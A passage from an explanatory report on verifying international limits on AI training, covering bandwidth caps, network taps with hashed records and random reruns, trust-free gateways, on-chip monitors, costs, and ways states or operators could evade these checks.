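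AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic because it considers simple checks in combination. Inspectors could examine the equipment by hand and question employees about their work, as they do at nuclear plants and banks. The article argues that together these checks would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for a large project at a declared site, where many people would have to keep the secret. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning that uses a hidden site, because most staff at the declared site would see only ordinary inference.

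### What inspectors would have to check

A cap works only if all of a pod's traffic goes through the limiter. An inspector would have to trace every cable that leaves the pod, including those for storage and management, and look inside the servers for undeclared network cards. Scher and Thiergart call for random visits, permanent cameras and supervision of the companies that supply the slow network equipment, so that no one modifies it to run faster.

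Radio is a particular danger because a hidden device as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 megabits per second, could transmit at 500 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart propose. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

The prover and the verifier must also trust the limiter. The prover may worry that it records private data, and the verifier may worry that it lets extra traffic through. Lucid Computing suggests installing two limiters in a row, one made by each side, so that traffic could never exceed the lower of their two limits. The operator could encrypt all data before it reached the limiters, because they only need to measure how much data passes through.

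Loading a model requires an exception to the cap. At 125 kilobytes per second, Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load. Even under Lucid Computing's cap, the 6-trillion-weight model that its pods are meant to serve would take about 13 hours. Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An evader could use that window to exchange training updates, but if each training step took ten seconds, the exchanges would be 17,280 steps apart. The longest interval in the original DiLoCo experiments was 2,000 steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer method, in which the operator sends the weights to a server the verifier trusts, and that server checks them before passing them on. Because loading a model sends data only inward, the equipment could also keep the outgoing link slow.

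Operators can remove a cap as easily as they install it, which is useful if governments later decide that large training runs are safe. But a country that left the agreement could also reconnect its pods quickly, whereas chips sold as fixed sets would keep their limits.

### What the cap costs ordinary users

A well-chosen cap should make little difference to someone asking a chatbot a question, because text needs little bandwidth. Users of AI agents would notice more of a difference, because under Lucid Computing's design a model can't open a website or run code from inside its pod. It has to ask a program outside the pod to do so, and the result comes back as a new request, probably to a different pod.

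The new pod doesn't have the conversation's KV cache, so it must process the whole conversation again. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests during a task and the conversation grows steadily to 100,000 tokens. A pod that kept its cache would process about 100,000 tokens. With random routing, the pods would process about 2.55 million, or 25 times as many. Prefill is faster per token than decode, so the total cost would rise by a smaller factor, but long tasks would become slower and more expensive. Lucid Computing acknowledges that random routing could reduce performance and that the effect needs more research.

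Bandwidth caps would hurt researchers more than they would hurt customers. A capped cluster is unsuitable for large experiments and for adapting a big model to new data across several pods. Lucid Computing expects caps to seriously disrupt teams that debug their software interactively or connect their models directly to stored data. Scientists also use AI chips for work such as weather simulation, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test. Simulations that run on many linked chips exchange data constantly and would probably slow down as much as training does.

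Such users would need separate clusters without a cap, and a government would need another way to check those clusters. Companies that both train and serve models could also no longer use spare inference chips for training at night, or move chips to a large training run at short notice.

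## Recording data-centre traffic for later inspection

A bandwidth cap can't show which model a group of chips is running. A verifier could learn more by recording a data centre's traffic with network taps, which copy the data on a link, and asking the operator to account for random samples of it. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims that governments might want to check: that a cluster does only inference, that it serves a specific model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Taps could help with all three, but as with a cap, the operator has to allow the equipment to be installed.

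### From declaration to rerun

Handing over the traffic itself would expose users' conversations and trade secrets, so the verifier receives only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long, that a formula computes from any amount of data. The same data always produces the same hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, or feasibly find different data with the same hash. The prover can therefore keep the data private, but can't change it after the tap has hashed it without being caught.

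Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, and related papers describe a procedure with five steps:

1. The prover declares what its chips are doing, including the code, data and models.
2. Taps copy the traffic, hash it in batches, record the time and send the hashes to the verifier. The prover stores the original data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
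4. For each one, the prover sends the original data to a secure facility, which hashes it again. If the hashes match, the data is what the tap recorded.
5. The facility reruns the declared model on the recorded inputs and checks that it gets the recorded outputs.

The verifier never sees the data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes disconnecting the facility from all outside networks so that nothing can leak.

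*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If a model sends one user a 120-token reply and then another user a 70-token reply, the first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover must supply both prompts and the facility must reproduce those 150 tokens.

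The batch size is a compromise. With one hash per month, a single check would mean rerunning a month of work. Hashing each packet separately would let the verifier guess what some packets contain. A packet with a single token has only about 200,000 possible contents, so the verifier could hash them all and find the match. Hashing 100 packets together makes such guessing impossible in practice.

### How many records to check

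The facility needs to rerun only a tiny share of the work. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, all *k* will pass with a probability of (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the prover has misreported 0.1% of its records and the verifier checks 3,200:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a larger data centre doesn't need more checks. Smaller violations take more checks to detect, and catching misreporting of 0.01% with the same probability takes 32,000.

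These checks take little compute. At 100 tokens per hash, 3,200 hashes cover 320,000 tokens of output. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would generate that much in less than two milliseconds. The facility also has to process the prompts, but the facility could still be very small compared with the cluster.

The formula applies only to false records, not to missing ones. Under the assumptions of MIRI's draft treaty, about 120 H100s could complete a banned training run in 100 days. If the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster used that many for such a run and claimed they were serving customers, it would have to falsify about 0.12% of its records, and 32 checks a day would have a 98% chance of exposing it by the end of the run. If the owner instead said the chips were idle or broken, it would leave no false records. The verifier must therefore also compare the declared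 work with what the whole cluster could have done.

Storing the original data is more demanding than checking it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token leaves the data centre wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting, which comes to 40 gigabytes per second for 100,000 chips, or 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. This is an upper estimate, since the prover could compress the data or leave out the repetitive formatting.

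### Taps at the edge and between chips

A tap at the edge of the building records what passes between the data centre and the outside world, mainly users' requests, the model's replies and administrators' commands. There is little of this traffic. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 Hopper chips produces 385,000 tokens per second and allows 250 bytes for each:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s, or 0.77 gigabits per second

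A data centre with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Real traffic could be much higher, so Cankaya calculates the cost for 100 times as much. The taps would then need about 300 optical transceivers and 150 FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture:

300 × $450 + 150 × $5,000 = $885,000

xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01%. That figure covers only parts. It leaves out the guards, cameras and inspections needed to make sure no traffic goes round the taps.

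Taps inside the data centre would have to handle far more data. The links that join one 256-chip group to others can carry about 205 terabits per second, which is more than 250,000 times the traffic that Cankaya expects at the group's edge and too much to store in full. Cankaya suggests tapping every link but recording only one at a time, using an optical switch to change links at random so that the prover couldn't predict which one was being recorded. Even a sample of 0.01% would be useful, because a single gradient or KV cache is practically unique to the calculation that produced it.

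| Location of taps | What they record | Coverage | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Requests, replies and administrators' commands | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Model weights, training data and saved copies of models | Everything, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between chips | Gradients, KV caches and other intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |

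The costs in the last two rows depend partly on how much existing optical equipment the operator has to replace.

Fibre is much easier to tap than copper. A simple splitter can divert 5% to 10% of the light in a fibre to the tap while the rest continues without delay. At the speeds of modern AI links, an electrical signal in copper is too weak and distorted to split this way. A copper tap has to read the signal, clean it up and send on a fresh copy, which adds 60 nanoseconds or more. The maker of the switch chips could instead build in a way to copy the traffic, but this would require its cooperation. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start.

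This is a serious gap because the fastest links in Nvidia's systems are copper. Splitters can't capture any of the traffic among the 72 chips in an NVL72 rack. Cankaya warns that a planned Nvidia system, the NVL576, could pre-train a model that would count as leading today inside a single rack. Google links more than 9,000 of its chips in one pod with fibre, but each fibre carries light in both directions, which makes splitting difficult. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses fibre where Nvidia uses copper, so it might be easier to tap if its simple transceivers can tolerate the loss of light.

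The supply of optical switches is another constraint. Cankaya cites an Epoch AI projection of 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by 2027. At one switch for every 256 H100-equivalents, tapping the links between all these chips would take about 390,000 switches, but manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023. Edge taps need so few parts that governments could install them first.

### A gateway with no shared processor

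Both sides need to trust the tap. The prover may fear that a tap built by the verifier will copy its secrets, and the verifier may fear that one built by the prover will omit some traffic. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but rivals have no reliable way to make one, because a saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, adds that nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and failed.

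Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. In their design, all traffic in and out of the data centre passes through a gateway. A processor chosen by the verifier computes the hashes and sends them out over a fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover has the original data, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else has left. Splitters contain no processor, and the design prevents either side from using its copy to interfere with the other's.

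The gateway must also counter hidden channels, which conceal messages inside ordinary-looking traffic. Some parts of a packet don't depend on the model's reply, and a rerun can't reproduce them. The gateway overwrites these parts and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the new values must be random, and if one side chose them alone, it could use them to send its own hidden messages. So the two sides each commit to a number, then reveal and combine the numbers. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one side is honest.

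Holding packets back delays them by roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, which chatbot users would hardly notice. Traffic between chips could not tolerate such a delay, so this type of gateway is suitable only at the edge.

Many of the parts needed to record this traffic already exist. The German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, has dozens of FPGA-based taps that record trading traffic, and similar devices handle up to 400 gigabits per second. Because traders have reasons to hide what they do, this is a useful precedent for accurate recording at high speed. It is a weaker precedent for security, because traders can't open the exchange's equipment, whereas a government could open taps located on its own territory.

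### What has been built

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software, and the simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed of a modern data-centre link. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device within a few months.

In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo Design tested the hashing step on a server with a 32-core processor, using traffic arriving over a 400-gigabit link. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger but fell behind when they were 512 bytes or smaller. Replies sent one token at a time travel in small packets, but a 256-chip group would send too few of them to strain such a server. Hashing traffic on the links between chips is harder. A data centre may have more than 10,000 of these links, and Amodo Design considers a server for each one impractical. A specialised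 Nvidia network processor reached only about 162 gigabits per second, so custom hardware will probably be necessary.

The test also showed a conflict with the gateway design. The two fastest methods were keyed hashes, which only someone with a secret key can compute. If the verifier kept the key from the prover, the prover could not forge records, but it also could not check what the tap sends out, at least until the verifier revealed the key. BLAKE3, a hash that needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

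No one appears to have published results from a complete system. In mid-2026, Amodo Design was building a pilot that combines taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing was running a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists the security of the rerun servers, assurance that taps are properly installed, and physical security as "not on track". Attempts to break the rerun process had not begun. Lucid Computing aims to have a complete system, tested against attacks, in a working data centre within 18 months.

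Ulyssean, which started in 2025 according to the startup investor Entrepreneurs First, makes hardware and software for AI data centres. In a recruitment notice on Crowd Supply's *teardown 2025 sponsorship* page, the company describes work on FPGA tools and on mathematically verifying its own systems. It does not appear to have published a tap prototype.

### Monitors inside the chip package

A monitor next to the processor could detect calculations that never cross a tapped link. The most developed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two components: a "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip and checks its activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. The checks run on the device, which releases only a signed certificate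 that the chip has followed the rules.

The guarantee processor could be a separate die in the package or part of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Petrie and Aarne like the second option because HBM holds the model's weights and gradients and every leading AI chip needs it. A processor there could take snapshots of the memory's contents or repeat a random share of the AI chip's calculations. Today's HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, but memory makers are trying to add it.

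HBM would also be a convenient place to require monitors, since three companies make almost all of it. If all three built them in, nearly every new AI chip made outside China would have one. The requirement would miss chips already in use and any that Huawei made with its stockpiled HBM or with memory from CXMT. An agreement that included China would also need CXMT to take part.

Unlike a tap, a FlexHEG device could also enforce a rule. A country that left an agreement could unplug its taps, but a chip with a suitable enclosure could disable itself if someone tried to remove the monitor. Countries would therefore need to trust the device more, because a flaw or back door could let a rival shut down their AI chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority.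 They concede that a government involved in the design could plant weaknesses that would be very hard to find.

The main drawback is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding monitors to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at best

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at worst

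If chipmakers started at the beginning of 2027, chips with monitors would become the dominant kind between late 2030 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. An early FlexHEG prototype does exist, but it measures a chip's power use rather than reading its data.

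Replacing each server's network card would be quicker. The card already handles the data passing between the server's chips and the wider network, and operators can swap it for one from another manufacturer. A replacement card could act as the monitor without any change to the AI chip. However, it would be easier to bypass than a monitor inside the chip package, and it would not capture data that stays on the copper links within a rack.

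### Cheating that taps would miss

Taps can record traffic only at sites the verifier knows about, so they depend on a register of clusters and on ways to find undeclared ones.

Even at a declared site, edge taps make it hard to get the results of secret work out but do not directly prevent the work. They strongly deter a company that wants to sell a secretly trained model, because customers' requests and the model's replies would have to pass through the taps. They are a weaker deterrent for a government that plans to leave the agreement, which could train a banned model, keep the weights inside the building and remove the taps when it was ready to use the model. Detecting the training itself would require taps between the chips, or a careful comparison of declared work with the cluster's capacity.

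Reruns may also fail to match for innocent reasons. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Occasionally the difference changes a token, which may then change every later token. If the facility accepts small mismatches, the prover can use the tolerance to hide information in the model's replies. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest hidden channel that would remain. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak an entire model within days.

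The best remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. This is already possible with many inference systems if the facility uses the same type of chip, the same software and the same grouping of requests. In April 2026 DeepSeek released software that gives identical results however an operator groups the requests, reportedly with little loss of speed. An agreement could require operators to use such software and record their settings. This would make the check much more reliable for inference, but give operators less freedom in how they run their systems.

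Every version of the scheme also assumes that the taps cover every route by which data can leave the building, so inspectors would have to search for hidden cables and radios, as they would under a bandwidth cap. Cankaya expects more exotic leaks, such as the radio signals that memory gives off, to pose negligible risk if the building has basic defences such as radio jamming and noise generators. But Cankaya treats physical security as a separate engineering problem and does not estimate its cost.

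### Objections from operators and governments

Operators have said little in public about taps, so most of the objections below are ones researchers anticipate. The most obvious is that taps could break or slow down the network. Cankaya calculates that a 256-chip group might earn $100,000 a day, and it would earn nothing while its only connection was down. The reply is that data-centre networks already contain more complicated devices that work reliably, and operators could install spares. This is more convincing for taps at the edge of the network than for taps between chips, where splitters dim the light on links that may have little light to spare, and a brief fault on one link can interrupt a whole training run.

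Customers' privacy is a harder problem. Some AI services promise to delete conversations immediately, but a prover that deleted them couldn't answer the verifier's challenges. Quick checks by the verifier would reduce the conflict by letting the prover delete the data after days instead of years. Some customers also use secure hardware that hides the encryption keys even from the operator, who then can't supply readable data. Nvidia plans to extend this kind of encryption to more of its systems. Customers who use it would have to accept weaker protection against the operator or use clusters that the verifier checks in some other way.

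A splitter only receives light, so a rival can't use it to alter the data and sabotage a training run. The edge gateway does handle live traffic, so Cankaya would let the prover compare what enters it with what comes out to check for tampering.

Governments may also doubt that rivals will keep to an agreement. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States could pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not do the same. Verification is meant to address that concern, but it can do so only if each side believes that the other has declared nearly all its chips. Some developers may be receptive, as Amodo Design reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

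States have accepted intrusive checks before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026) studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and found that in bilateral treaties the two sides inspected each other 95% of the time. An agreement between the United States and China would probably follow that pattern, which favours a gateway that doesn't need a neutral party to build it.

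Missile inspectors had an easier task, though, because they knew what a banned missile looked like and the design rarely changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their procedures continually. An inspectorate would also need people who understand the newest systems, but international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 or more.
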